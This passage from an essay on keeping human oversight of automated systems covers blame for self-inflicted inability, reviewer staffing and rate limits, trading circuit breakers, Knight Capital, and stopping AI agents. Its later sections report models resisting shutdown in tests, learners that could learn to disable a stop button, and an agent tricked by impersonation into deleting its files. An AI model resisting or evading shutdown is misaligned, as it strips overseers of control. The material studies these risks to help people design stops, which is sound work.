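This is a duty to preserve one's future ability. By five, Adams can no longer make the meeting, so his duty to meet Brown has gone, but he has already breached his duty to stay away from the film. But the derivation yields a duty to take a particular step only if the later act is impossible without it. If Adams could watch the film and still arrive by helicopter, he would have to keep one of the two routes open, and he could choose which.

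Kühler (2015), in *Demanding the Impossible*, doubts that duties and abilities need two dates, one for when a person has them and one for when the person acts. He objects that if people can now do whatever they will later become able to do, then a three-year-old can already drive a car, though only "remotely". He prefers to say that a speaker at next week's conference has either two duties, to prepare a paper beforehand and to present it next week, or one complex duty that covers both. Both versions still require the preparation, so his objection does not undermine the duty to preserve ability.

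It is harder to say what people ought to do if they are going to behave badly anyway. Zimmerman describes Matt, who ought to attend a meeting in Los Angeles and, if he misses it, ought to attend one in Chicago. Matt could go to Los Angeles but will not. Zimmerman denies that Matt therefore ought to go to Chicago. As long as Matt can still catch the plane, he ought to go to Los Angeles. Likewise, a company cannot argue that, since it is going to dismiss its experts anyway, its only duty is to prepare an apology.

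Goldman gives more weight to people's weaknesses, and argues that they must sometimes choose a lesser act that they will carry out over a better one that they will bungle. This is sensible, since a company that cuts training whenever profits fall should not choose an arrangement that is safe only with well-trained reviewers. But taken too far, the same reasoning would excuse a company from keeping experts because it would have ignored them.

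### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Dated duties establish when somebody did wrong, but not whether that person is also to blame for the harm that came later. A driver who is very drunk at midnight may be unable to brake in time, but most people blame him for the crash as well as for the drinking. Philosophers explain this by *tracing*. A person who lacks control or understanding when the harm occurs can still be to blame for it if the lack results from something he freely did earlier, when he could reasonably have foreseen where it might lead.

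Manuel Vargas attacked the last part of this account in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). One of his examples is Jeff, a manager who lays people off with casual cruelty. Jeff became this way by deliberately copying, as an unpopular teenager, the unpleasant boys who did well with girls, and he can no longer see what is wrong with his manner. The teenage Jeff could hardly have foreseen that he would one day mistreat employees. Vargas thinks many cases are like this, because people form their characters and habits long before they know what will depend on them. Requiring foresight for tracing would therefore excuse people whom almost everyone blames, but dropping the requirement would mean blaming people for what they had no way of knowing.

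John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Vargas describes the outcome in too much detail. The teenager could not foresee those layoffs, but he could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. Other philosophers do without tracing and hold that the drunk driver is to blame for taking an unjustified risk when he drank with his car outside, and that the crash is simply the result.

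The reply by Fischer and Tognazzini is convincing when a deployer dismantles its safeguards all at once. The experts were there to deal with unpredicted errors, so the board could foresee that without them some error would go uncorrected, even though nobody in the boardroom could have predicted which one. The reply is less convincing when the ability to oversee the system is lost gradually. A reviewer retires and nobody replaces her, the practice sessions lapse, and a colleague forgets how the old forms worked. Each step looks harmless, and perhaps no reasonable manager would have foreseen the result from any single decision.

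The deployer can still be criticized in that case, because Goodin's task responsibility includes checking that the process still works. A manager who could not have foreseen the loss of skill in the first year could have discovered it in the third by asking the staff to handle a day's cases by hand. If she never asked, that is a separate, more recent fault, and it is easier to show that she could have foreseen its consequences.

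### The driver who knew about his seizures

Criminal courts face the same problem, because they normally convict people only for conduct they could control. Lawyers call the solution *actio libera in causa* (Latin for "an action free in its cause"). It allows a court to hold someone responsible for what he did while unable to control his conduct if he freely put himself in that state.

The best-known American example is *People v. Decina*, which New York's highest court decided in 1956. Emil Decina was driving alone in Buffalo when he had an epileptic seizure, and his car killed four children. He could not steer or brake, but the court still upheld the charge of causing death by culpably negligent driving, because he knew a seizure might strike at any time and chose to drive alone. (It also ordered a new trial, since the jury had heard evidence from a doctor that should have stayed confidential.)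 The court placed his fault in the choice to drive, which he made when he was conscious and could have stayed at home.

Judge Charles Desmond objected that on this reasoning Decina was driving recklessly from the moment he set off, whether or not he had an accident, and that nobody could tell how many other licensed drivers with medical conditions the ruling would cover. Vranas could accept the first point, since the man who boards the plane does wrong even if the bride cancels. The second point raises a real difficulty. Almost everyone faces some small chance of sudden collapse, and a man who has his first seizure at the wheel has done nothing wrong, so the verdict must depend on how likely the collapse was and how much the driver knew.

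German courts have found that the answer also depends on how the law defines the offence. In 1996 the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a driver who had drunk so much that he was not criminally responsible when he killed two border officials. The court refused to use *actio libera in causa* to convict him of offences that consist in driving, because a person who is drinking is not yet driving. It upheld his conviction for negligent homicide without needing the doctrine, because that offence consists in carelessly causing a death, and his drinking was a careless cause.

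A duty of oversight can prescribe either conduct or a result. A rule that a reviewer must look at each rejection before it goes out prescribes conduct, and when no reviewer is left, it is hard to say who broke it. A duty to ensure that applicants are not unfairly rejected prescribes a result, and a deployer can breach it months before any unfair rejection occurs. Drafters of contracts or regulations on oversight would do well to include a duty that prescribes a result.

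### What ordinary people say

Some philosophers have appealed to ordinary usage to decide whether Adams's duty survives, and psychologists have tested that usage. In *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, Buckwalter and Turri (2015) ran eight experiments. In the first, 80 Americans read that Walter had promised to collect Brown from the airport but could not, because of either a serious car accident or clinical depression. They then chose one of four statements that combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". "Obligated but not able" was chosen by 80% after the accident story and 88% after the depression story. In the second experiment, 160 people read about a playground safety worker who sees broken glass and is struck by paralysis in his legs or by a panic attack. Between 88% and 98% said that he still had a duty to pick up the glass, or still ought to. Judgments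 of blame differed more between the accident and depression stories. On a scale from 1 to 7, Walter's average blame rating was 1.95 after the accident and 4.49 when he was depressed, and only 32% of those who read about the depression thought that he was literally unable to go.

Neither Walter nor the safety worker was at fault. In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016) varied whether the person was at fault. Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to go and sits at home until 11:45. Participants rated whether it was still true at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) report in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’* that 68% denied it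 when the car had broken down, while 60% affirmed it when he had stayed at home on purpose. They take this as evidence that "ought" does not entail "can", and suggest that philosophers came to believe otherwise by confusing "ought" with "blame".

Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that Buckwalter and Turri's participants were only summarising the story, in which Walter first takes on an obligation and then loses the ability to fulfil it. They repeated the airport case with 123 people and varied the wording of the answers. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated, but not able". With the new wording, 88% said that Walter's inability freed him from the obligation, and just 5% said that he was obligated in spite of it. In another study, they asked people who had chosen "obligated, but not able" whether they meant that Walter was *still* obligated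 after the accident, and 23 out of 31 said no. When the questions were clearer, 126 of 127 participants said that Walter had no obligation once he was in hospital. The majority was smaller where more was at stake, at 79% for a lifeguard who could reach only one of two drowning swimmers and 73% for a paralysed man watching a child drown.

These results undermine most of Buckwalter and Turri's case but not that of Chituc and colleagues, because Kurthy and colleagues did not test self-inflicted inability and do not extend their conclusion to it. Kurthy and colleagues suggest, however, that participants may have misread the odd story of a man who strands himself at home without telling his friend. In *“Ought Implies Can,” Framing Effects, and “Empirical Refutations”*, Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi also found people who said that someone ought to do what he could not, but the answers changed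 with whether participants judged as the actor or as an observer, which makes the raw percentages seem unreliable.

The most useful evidence on self-inflicted inability comes from asking people what they meant. Thompson (2019) repeated part of Chituc and colleagues' experiment, but had participants think aloud and interviewed them afterwards. In one story, Brown has agreed to meet a friend at the cinema at six and deliberately dawdles until he can no longer get there in time. The ratings were much as before, and participants tended to agree that he ought to make it. But Schwitzgebel (2022), who supervised the work, reports in *Qualitative Research Reveals a Potentially Huge Problem for Standard Methods* that almost 90% of them respected "ought implies can". Some meant that Brown ought to try, and others that he should have left by 5:45, when he could still have made it.

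The second group gave, unprompted, the answer that Goldman and Vranas defend. A survey cannot show that Goldman and Vranas are right, since most people might be mistaken about duty. But it removes the objection that philosophers invented the dated account to save a principle. Participants in Chituc and colleagues' experiment also judged the man who stays at home more harshly than the man whose car breaks down, however one reads "ought", so people do not accept inability as an excuse from someone who caused it.

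### A deployer that dismantles its own safeguards

Suppose the retail chain once had fifteen recruiters, enough to check every application carefully. When it buys the AI agent in January, it dismisses all fifteen and closes the inbox where they received applications. In February it hires the recruitment officer. In March a software update makes the agent reject everyone with a gap in their employment history, and thousands of people receive rejections before anyone notices. The chain announces that nobody could have intervened.

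This is true of March, and it excuses the officer, who did not dismiss anyone or close anything. It does not excuse the chain, because in January the chain could still have protected the March applicants and should have kept some way of doing so. The argument about the cancelled wedding implies that the chain would have been at fault even if the update had never come.

The chain would still be doing wrong in March if the recruiters had all left voluntarily, because it may not rely on an overseer who cannot do the job. But because it helped cause the loss, it is more to blame for the harm. It also has a weaker excuse than a chain that never had enough recruiters, which might plead that hiring them takes time and money, because this chain already had them and has been spending the savings from their loss since January.

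If, as Sattlegger and colleagues hold, only people can be morally responsible, the blame for the January decision stays with those who made it, even if the directors have since changed. But as soon as a new director learns that nobody can step in, she has duties she can fulfil, such as pausing the agent, reopening the rejections and hiring people who can judge them.

A duty to preserve the ability to intervene requires a particular step only if no other would serve, so the chain may give up any one safeguard as long as another does the same job. The duty forbids steps that would foreseeably leave nobody able to intervene while the agent keeps running. Before taking other steps that remove a safeguard, the chain must put a replacement in place.

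| What the chain has | What the duty forbids | What it allows at a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Dismissing the last people who can judge an application | Replacing them, after the newcomers have shown that they can do the work |
| A manual procedure | Scrapping it before anything else works | Retiring it, and accepting that hiring stops whenever the agent fails |
| Skill | Ignoring signs that staff can no longer work unaided | Leaving daily work to the agent and paying staff to practise, since skill fades with disuse |
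| Freedom to stop | Signing a contract that rules out pausing the agent | Paying the supplier more for the right to pause |
| Knowledge of failures | Closing the complaints channel so that bad news does not arrive | Automating the channel, and paying someone to read what it collects |

Stronger reasons can outweigh even the prohibitions, because Vranas's duties are *pro tanto*, meaning that each is a reason but not necessarily a decisive one. A hospital might rightly move its last expert reviewer to an emergency ward during a disaster, even though that would leave no one to correct a diagnostic system. It would then have to switch the system off or, if patients would be worse off without it, restrict its use and bring the reviewer back as soon as possible. Saving on salaries is a much weaker reason, particularly when the applicants bear the risk and the chain keeps the money.

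## Limits on the speed and volume of automated action

A deployer with too few reviewers can hire more people or slow the system down. Slowing it reduces output but gives the same people more time for each decision. The deployer can calculate how far the system has to slow down.

### How many reviewers a given speed requires

The number of reviewers, N, has to satisfy

N ≥ λs / (60u)

Here λ is the number of actions that need review each hour, s is the minutes one review takes, and u is the fraction of an hour that a reviewer can spend reviewing, after breaks, messages and handovers. Each hour therefore brings λs minutes of review work, and one reviewer can do 60u minutes of it.

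Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that takes 1,200 actions an hour, mostly refunds and changes to orders. The shop wants people to review 5% of them, so λ is 60 reviews an hour. If each review takes 4 minutes, that makes 240 minutes of work every hour. With u at 0.6, each reviewer supplies 36 minutes of review an hour. Dividing 240 by 36 gives 6.67, so the shop needs seven reviewers.

If the shop has only two, it can turn the formula round and solve for speed. Let A be the agent's actions per hour and p the share that needs review:

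A ≤ 60uN / (ps)

Two reviewers together have 72 minutes for reviews each hour, which is enough for 18 four-minute reviews. To review 5% of the agent's actions, the shop must therefore limit the agent to 360 actions an hour. It could keep the full speed of 1,200 actions an hour by reviewing only 1.5% of them or by cutting each review to 72 seconds, but the reviewers would then catch less.

By the same arithmetic, the retail chain needs more recruiters than it first appeared to. Fifteen recruiters can check 1,200 applications in a day, at six minutes each, only if they do nothing else for eight hours. If u is 0.6, the chain needs 25 recruiters.

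Even that is a minimum, because the formula uses averages. The shop's seven reviewers can handle 63 cases an hour, three more than arrive. If a fault doubles the number of flagged cases for a single hour, 57 are left over, and with capacity for only three extra cases an hour, the reviewers need 19 hours to clear them. Software faults tend to produce such bursts, since a program that makes a mistake once will usually repeat it on every similar case. A deployer therefore needs either spare reviewers or a limit that slows the agent when the queue grows.

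Speed also determines how much damage a fault does before anyone reacts. If every action goes wrong and it takes half an hour to notice and stop the agent, the shop has 600 bad actions to repair if the agent was running at full speed, and 180 if it was running at the lower speed.

### Brakes that stop a whole market

Financial markets have the most developed limits of this kind, because computers there have long traded faster than people can follow. The broadest are the market-wide circuit breakers in the United States, which trigger in three stages, when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous day's close.

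- If the index falls by 7%, all share trading stops for 15 minutes.
- If it falls by 13%, trading stops for another 15 minutes. Neither of these halts applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards.
- If it falls by 20% at any time, the market closes for the day.

On 9 March 2020, as Fortune (2020) reported, the market had been open for less than five minutes when the first halt began.

A single share can collapse while the index barely moves, so individual shares have price bands. The exchanges set each band around the share's average price over the past five minutes. If a large company's share has averaged $100, a 5% band runs from $95 to $105, and the share may not trade outside it. If the price reaches the edge and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. In the last 25 minutes of the day, when prices normally move more, this band is twice as wide.

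Price bands came in after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and rebounded within minutes. The fall was too shallow to trip the market-wide breaker of the time, but it tripped a smaller device at CME Group, a Chicago exchange operator. This paused trading for five seconds in the E-Mini, a futures contract based on the S&P 500 share index. The pause began at 2:45:28 p.m., according to the final findings of staff at the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released on 30 September 2010 and listed on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. When trading resumed, the E-Mini's price steadied and soon began to recover.

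CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery because it gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders, which brought buyers back. CME Group had an interest in saying so, and the recovery may have had other causes. The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton saw several factors at work in both the plunge and the rebound, though in his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* he too called for "deep breath mechanisms" in fast markets. The pause also did little for individual shares, some of which kept falling after the futures had begun to recover, and a few of which traded at a penny. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a broader pause, in which a sharp move in one leading contract also briefly stops trading in related futures and options.

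### Limits inside each trading firm

A market-wide halt stops every firm, including those whose systems work perfectly, so regulators also require each firm to limit its own computers. The SEC adopted its main rule on this, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker with access to an exchange to check every order before it goes out. The broker must set a credit or capital threshold in advance for each customer and for itself, and reject any order that would exceed it. It must also reject orders whose price or size looks wrong and orders that seem to be duplicates. The broker must keep these financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so customers cannot raise their own. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

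The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can, in an emergency, immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader sent each order, so that it can cancel the bad ones and leave the rest. It also needs a policy on when to use the kill function, and must test its emergency arrangements every year. If a firm's systems are too badly broken to cancel its orders, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires the exchange to do it on request. A kill function cannot reverse trades that have already gone through, so its usefulness depends on how quickly somebody uses it.

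The EU rules on trading firms rely heavily on limits that work without anyone watching. Before a firm switches on an algorithm, it must cap the number and value of orders, the positions the algorithm may build up and the number of exchanges it may use. The firm must also cap the number of messages it sends to an exchange. A "repeated automated execution throttle" counts how often the firm has applied a trading strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. People must also monitor trading as it happens, with alerts that reach them within five seconds.

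### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading, had no adequate limit on one of its main order routers when the router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is the official account, from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In late July a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the order marker that had once activated it. The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was meant to stop once the original was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count, and it never retested the function. On 1 August the eighth server received 212 small customer orders and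 kept trading after they were filled. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not show the limit or sound an alarm, it lagged when trading was heavy, and it could not block orders because it was not linked to the router. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails identifying the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, the staff had some epistemic access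 but no causal power.

A hard limit would have helped more than better staff. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of more than $2 million a second that morning, so a $2 million limit that blocked further orders would have taken effect almost at once. Knight knew how to build such a limit, since one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much. It had also been warned in October 2011, when it used leftover test data for live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million, but it fixed that system without checking whether others needed limits. Knight could have foreseen that some router would one day send orders it shouldn't, even though nobody could have predicted the missed server, and that is enough to trace the blame to its earlier failure to add limits.

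Rule 15c3-5 already applied to Knight, so having a rule was not enough either. Similar weaknesses persist. In February 2026 the EU's financial markets supervisor published a briefing on algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026). According to the text in RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), most firms have controls that check orders before they are sent, but practices are "often divergent and not always robust". The briefing also advises firms that buy their algorithms to ensure they can suspend trading without the supplier's consent. In the United States, FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees brokers, lists firms that set their limits at unreasonable levels for their business. A deployer can therefore claim a limit as a safeguard even when it is too high ever to take effect.

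### Limits for AI agents

An AI agent that sends emails or changes records can act faster than its overseers can follow, just as a trading algorithm can. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's digital economy regulator, IMDA, calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. It advises organisations to set limits in advance on what an agent can reach and do, and to require a person's approval at important points. It also describes how errors multiply when agents work together. If one agent invents an inventory figure, the agents that receive it may order far too much or too little, and a malfunctioning agent may flood other systems with requests. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that IMDA released a new version in May that covers agents in warehouses, delivery networks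 and public spaces.

Also in May, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Its main instruction, which TinyFish quotes, is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised setting explicit limits on what agents plan and do on their own, and having alerts and a way to stop them. In its design criteria, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to give each agent only the tools it needs, and to plan for what happens when an agent reaches a tool's rate limit and can make no further requests.

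Deployers still have to turn such advice into numbers, and they have four main kinds of limit to choose from.

| Limit | What it restricts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Actions per minute or hour | It counts requests to the AI model, and a single request leads to a thousand deletions |
| Spending cap | Money the agent can use | The harmful action is free, like a rejection email |
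| Limit on parallel agents | Agents running at the same time | Each agent has its own quota, and nobody adds them up |
| Delayed execution | How soon an action takes effect | Nobody looks at the action during the wait |

Companies that sell access to AI models commonly cap how many requests a customer can send, and many let customers set a budget. Such caps protect the seller's servers and the customer's bank balance. They protect third parties only by accident, because they have no connection to the number of actions a reviewer can check. A cap on the agent's own actions comes closer. The blogger raveenb, in a guide for people who build agents, shows settings for an agent that writes and schedules posts. It may take ten actions per session by itself, may not delete data, and must ask before it changes a budget. (Whether people read such requests before they agree is a separate problem.)

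FINRA found that some brokers relied on several separate controls without considering them together, for example by failing to add up the messages sent through different connections. This mistake is easy to repeat with agents. The online shop could make it by capping each agent at 360 actions an hour and then starting ten of them. The ten could take 3,600 actions an hour, which would call for 180 reviews an hour from two people who can do 18 between them. The limit has to apply to the agents' combined actions, so that ten agents get 36 an hour each.

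Delaying execution gives reviewers more time but, unlike a rate limit, does not reduce their work. A 24-hour hold on rejections would let the recruitment officer's override take effect before an applicant hears anything, and it would let reviewers handle a busy morning's cases in a quiet afternoon. But if the shop kept its agent at full speed with two reviewers, the queue would grow by 42 cases an hour, reaching 336 after an eight-hour day, and the agent would carry them out unreviewed when the hold expired. A hold can therefore deal with peaks, but when the average load is too high, the shop also needs a lower speed or more reviewers.

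### What slowing down costs

Delay can do harm of its own. If a hospital's AI system flags a suspected stroke, holding the alert until somebody has checked it could cost the patient more than a false alarm would. Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let q be the share of actions that are wrong, c the share of wrong actions that reviewers catch during the hold, H the harm that catching one prevents, and D the harm done by holding one action. Leaving aside the reviewers' wages, a hold does more good than harm if

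qcH > D

Suppose 2% of the retail chain's rejections are unfair and reviewers catch half of those. The chain then holds 100 rejections for every one it corrects, so the hold makes sense if an unfair rejection is more than 100 times as bad as hearing bad news a day late, which it plausibly is. For stroke alerts, the harm from delay (D) is large, so a hold probably isn't justified. If reviewers are so overloaded that the share of errors they catch (c) is close to zero, a hold delays everyone and corrects almost nothing, which is another reason to get the speed right before adding one.

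The inequality also suggests slowing only some actions. The chain could send invitations immediately but hold rejections, and the shop could hold only large refunds. A sudden halt also needs care, because stopping an agent halfway through a task may leave a customer charged for an order that the agent never placed. The EU's trading rules require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

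Competition is a harder problem, because a firm that slows its agent may lose business to one that doesn't, and the public may be no safer if customers move to the faster firm. Financial markets have some experience of this. When US regulators published their first findings on the flash crash in May 2010, SEC chair Mary Schapiro said that differences between the exchanges' rules had made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. One early theory was that when a single exchange slowed trading in a falling share, orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. The final report did not find that this was a dominant cause, but the worry helps explain why market-wide breakers stop every exchange together and why Rule 15c3-5 binds every broker with direct access to an exchange.

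Competitive pressure is a good argument for a common limit on AI agents, which regulators would have to set, but a weaker argument for firms to do nothing in the meantime. Applicants have just as strong a claim not to face unreasonable risk when a rival employer treats its own applicants worse. The chain may also lose little by slowing down, since waiting a day to reject some applicants doesn't drive good candidates elsewhere. And speed without limits is risky for the firm itself, as Knight's losses showed.

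The remaining objection is that an automatic halt gives people time but doesn't tell them what went wrong. The five-second pause in the flash crash was far too short for anyone to work out the cause, but it was enough because prices had fallen for no lasting reason and traders only needed a moment to place new orders. A committee that advised the SEC and the CFTC said the pause had worked well, but that one so short might not be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In March 2020, as news of the pandemic drove prices down, the 15-minute breaker tripped on three more days that month.

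Knight's engineers made the problem worse during the 45 minutes they had to fix it. They tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old function there too. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. If they had halted trading first, they could have made the same mistake without sending millions more orders, even though they still would not have understood the fault. A halt is therefore useful even when people are slow to understand a fault, because it limits the damage in the meantime.

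Once a limit has stopped the system, the danger lies in restarting it. If the person who restarts it knows only that it stopped, she may let the fault continue. She needs a record of what tripped the limit and which actions came just before. She can also restart it slowly. If the shop brings its agent back at 120 actions an hour, the same two reviewers can check 15% of what it does instead of 5%, and they have a better chance of seeing the fault before the agent returns to its usual speed.

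## Stopping an AI system and undoing what it did

A rate limit or spending cap catches only the kinds of fault that someone anticipated when setting it. When other faults occur, a person has to stop the system. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement on AI safety research and practice by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a principle of *interruptibility*, under which people can safely pause, redirect or stop an AI agent at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. The Consensus also counts reversing the agent's actions as part of interruptibility. Because reversing actions needs different tools, this section treats it separately as *reversibility*, people's ability to undo an action's effects at acceptable cost.

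The Consensus divides the work much as the AI Act does. Designers build the controls and place them in the software around the agent, where its own reasoning cannot affect them. Deployers decide how serious a warning sign must be before somebody intervenes. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs, which may be the deployer or a cloud company, must also repair what the agent did there.

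Designers should also offer several strengths of intervention. For the online shop's agent, they might work like this:

- **Throttling:** the agent drops from 360 actions an hour to 60 while somebody looks into a run of odd refunds.
- **Pausing:** it finishes the order it is working on and starts no other.
- **Isolation:** it keeps running, so that engineers can study it, but loses access to payments and customer records.
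- **Termination:** the shop ends the agent's processes and cancels its passwords and keys.

An overseer should also be able to redirect the agent, for example by telling it to stop handling refunds but continue with changes of address. The milder steps are useful because she will often suspect a problem long before she can prove it, and she may hesitate to shut down the whole shop on a suspicion.

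### What a working stop requires

The first requirement is a signal that the system cannot block. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that a language model only produces text. A separate program, which holds the passwords, carries out the model's requests, such as issuing a refund. That program is ordinary software, and people can stop it by cancelling a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. A written instruction to allow shutdown is much weaker because it is just another input for the model to process. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests of the kind that *ShutdownMod* (2026) reviews, though Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the evidence too limited for broad conclusions.

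Outsiders can also attack the mechanism that stops a system. In 2017 investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered the software only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

A stop can also be too easy to trigger. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Checking identities would have prevented this, but it can block the person who most needs to stop the system. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person at home is a child with no account. A sensible compromise is to let almost anyone pause a system, but reserve deletion, termination and restarting for people who have proved who they are.

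The second requirement is a known delay between the command to stop and the stop itself. In 1898 the rules of London's Metropolitan Railway told the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, clipping small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next driver. The distance had to allow for how far a train travels while braking. As trains became faster, the guard had to walk farther, until the method was no longer practical. An AI agent also needs time to stop. If the shop's agent takes 1,200 actions an hour and a pause needs 90 seconds to reach every copy of it, it will take another 30 actions after the overseer presses the button. She can allow for this only if the designer has measured the delay.

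The system also needs a safe state to stop in. Cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause the explosion that operators want to prevent, so they shut it down in a fixed order. Machinery standards distinguish cutting the power immediately from bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it. On many trains, pulling the passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes, because passengers can get out more safely at a platform than in a tunnel.

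A stopped system can also look safe when it stays stopped only as long as something else keeps working. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air leaked away, and after hours at rest the train rolled into the town, killing 47 people.

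Stopped agents similarly leave behind tasks they have scheduled and instructions they have sent. If the recruitment officer pauses her agent at noon, a mail server may still send the rejections that the agent queued at eleven. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which steps belong together, so that a pause either completes them all or cancels them all. The designer also has to give the overseer a list of what is still pending.

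Finally, someone must be able to repair the effects. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Switching the agent off would not immediately restore the water supply, because the plants need days to recover. The retail chain needs someone who can find the applicants the agent wrongly rejected and has the authority to reopen their applications.

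Even a good way to stop a system only helps if someone uses it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody used the stop within about two minutes. One case is weak evidence that the campaign worked, but reminders are easy to try.

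Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 entries in a public database of AI incidents. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could in principle have stopped it, they mostly lacked legal authority in cases such as fraud or biased scoring, and mostly lacked the technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. The 80% figure probably overstates how rarely people stop AI systems, because an error stopped in time may never reach such a database.

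### Learners that do not learn to avoid interruption

Early theoretical work on stopping AI dealt with the danger that a system might learn from being interrupted. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. In their example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. By the same process, a robot might learn to disable its stop button.

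Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not bias what it learns in the long run. It ends up behaving as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether a learner has this property depends on how it revises its estimates. A common method called Q-learning revises its estimate of an action's value towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the action just earned, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of taking action a′ in the next situation, s′. "Max" means the method uses the value of the best next action available, whether or not the robot takes it. Another method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next. So if a person forces the robot to stand still, this lowers Sarsa's estimate but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible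 and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

Their proof requires that a press of the button at first works only with some probability, which rises towards certainty over time, because constant interruption could keep the robot from exploring enough to learn its task. That condition would be unacceptable in an emergency stop. The theory is about what a learner picks up from interruptions, and engineers still have to build a button that works every time.

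*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the idea to several agents learning side by side. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small test world with a button that disables interruptions. It also noted that policy-gradient methods, which developers now use in training language models, are not safely interruptible without modification. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the guarantee as holding for particular algorithms and only in the limit, so a deployer cannot assume that it applies to the agent they buy.

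### What a stop is worth when the overseer makes mistakes

Researchers have also modelled when an AI system would have reason to keep its off switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. If she always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she allows the plan when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is strictly better as long as the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good for her and some to its being bad.

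Suppose that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that stopping is worth 0. Then on average:

Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

Deferring to a perfect overseer: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0 = 8

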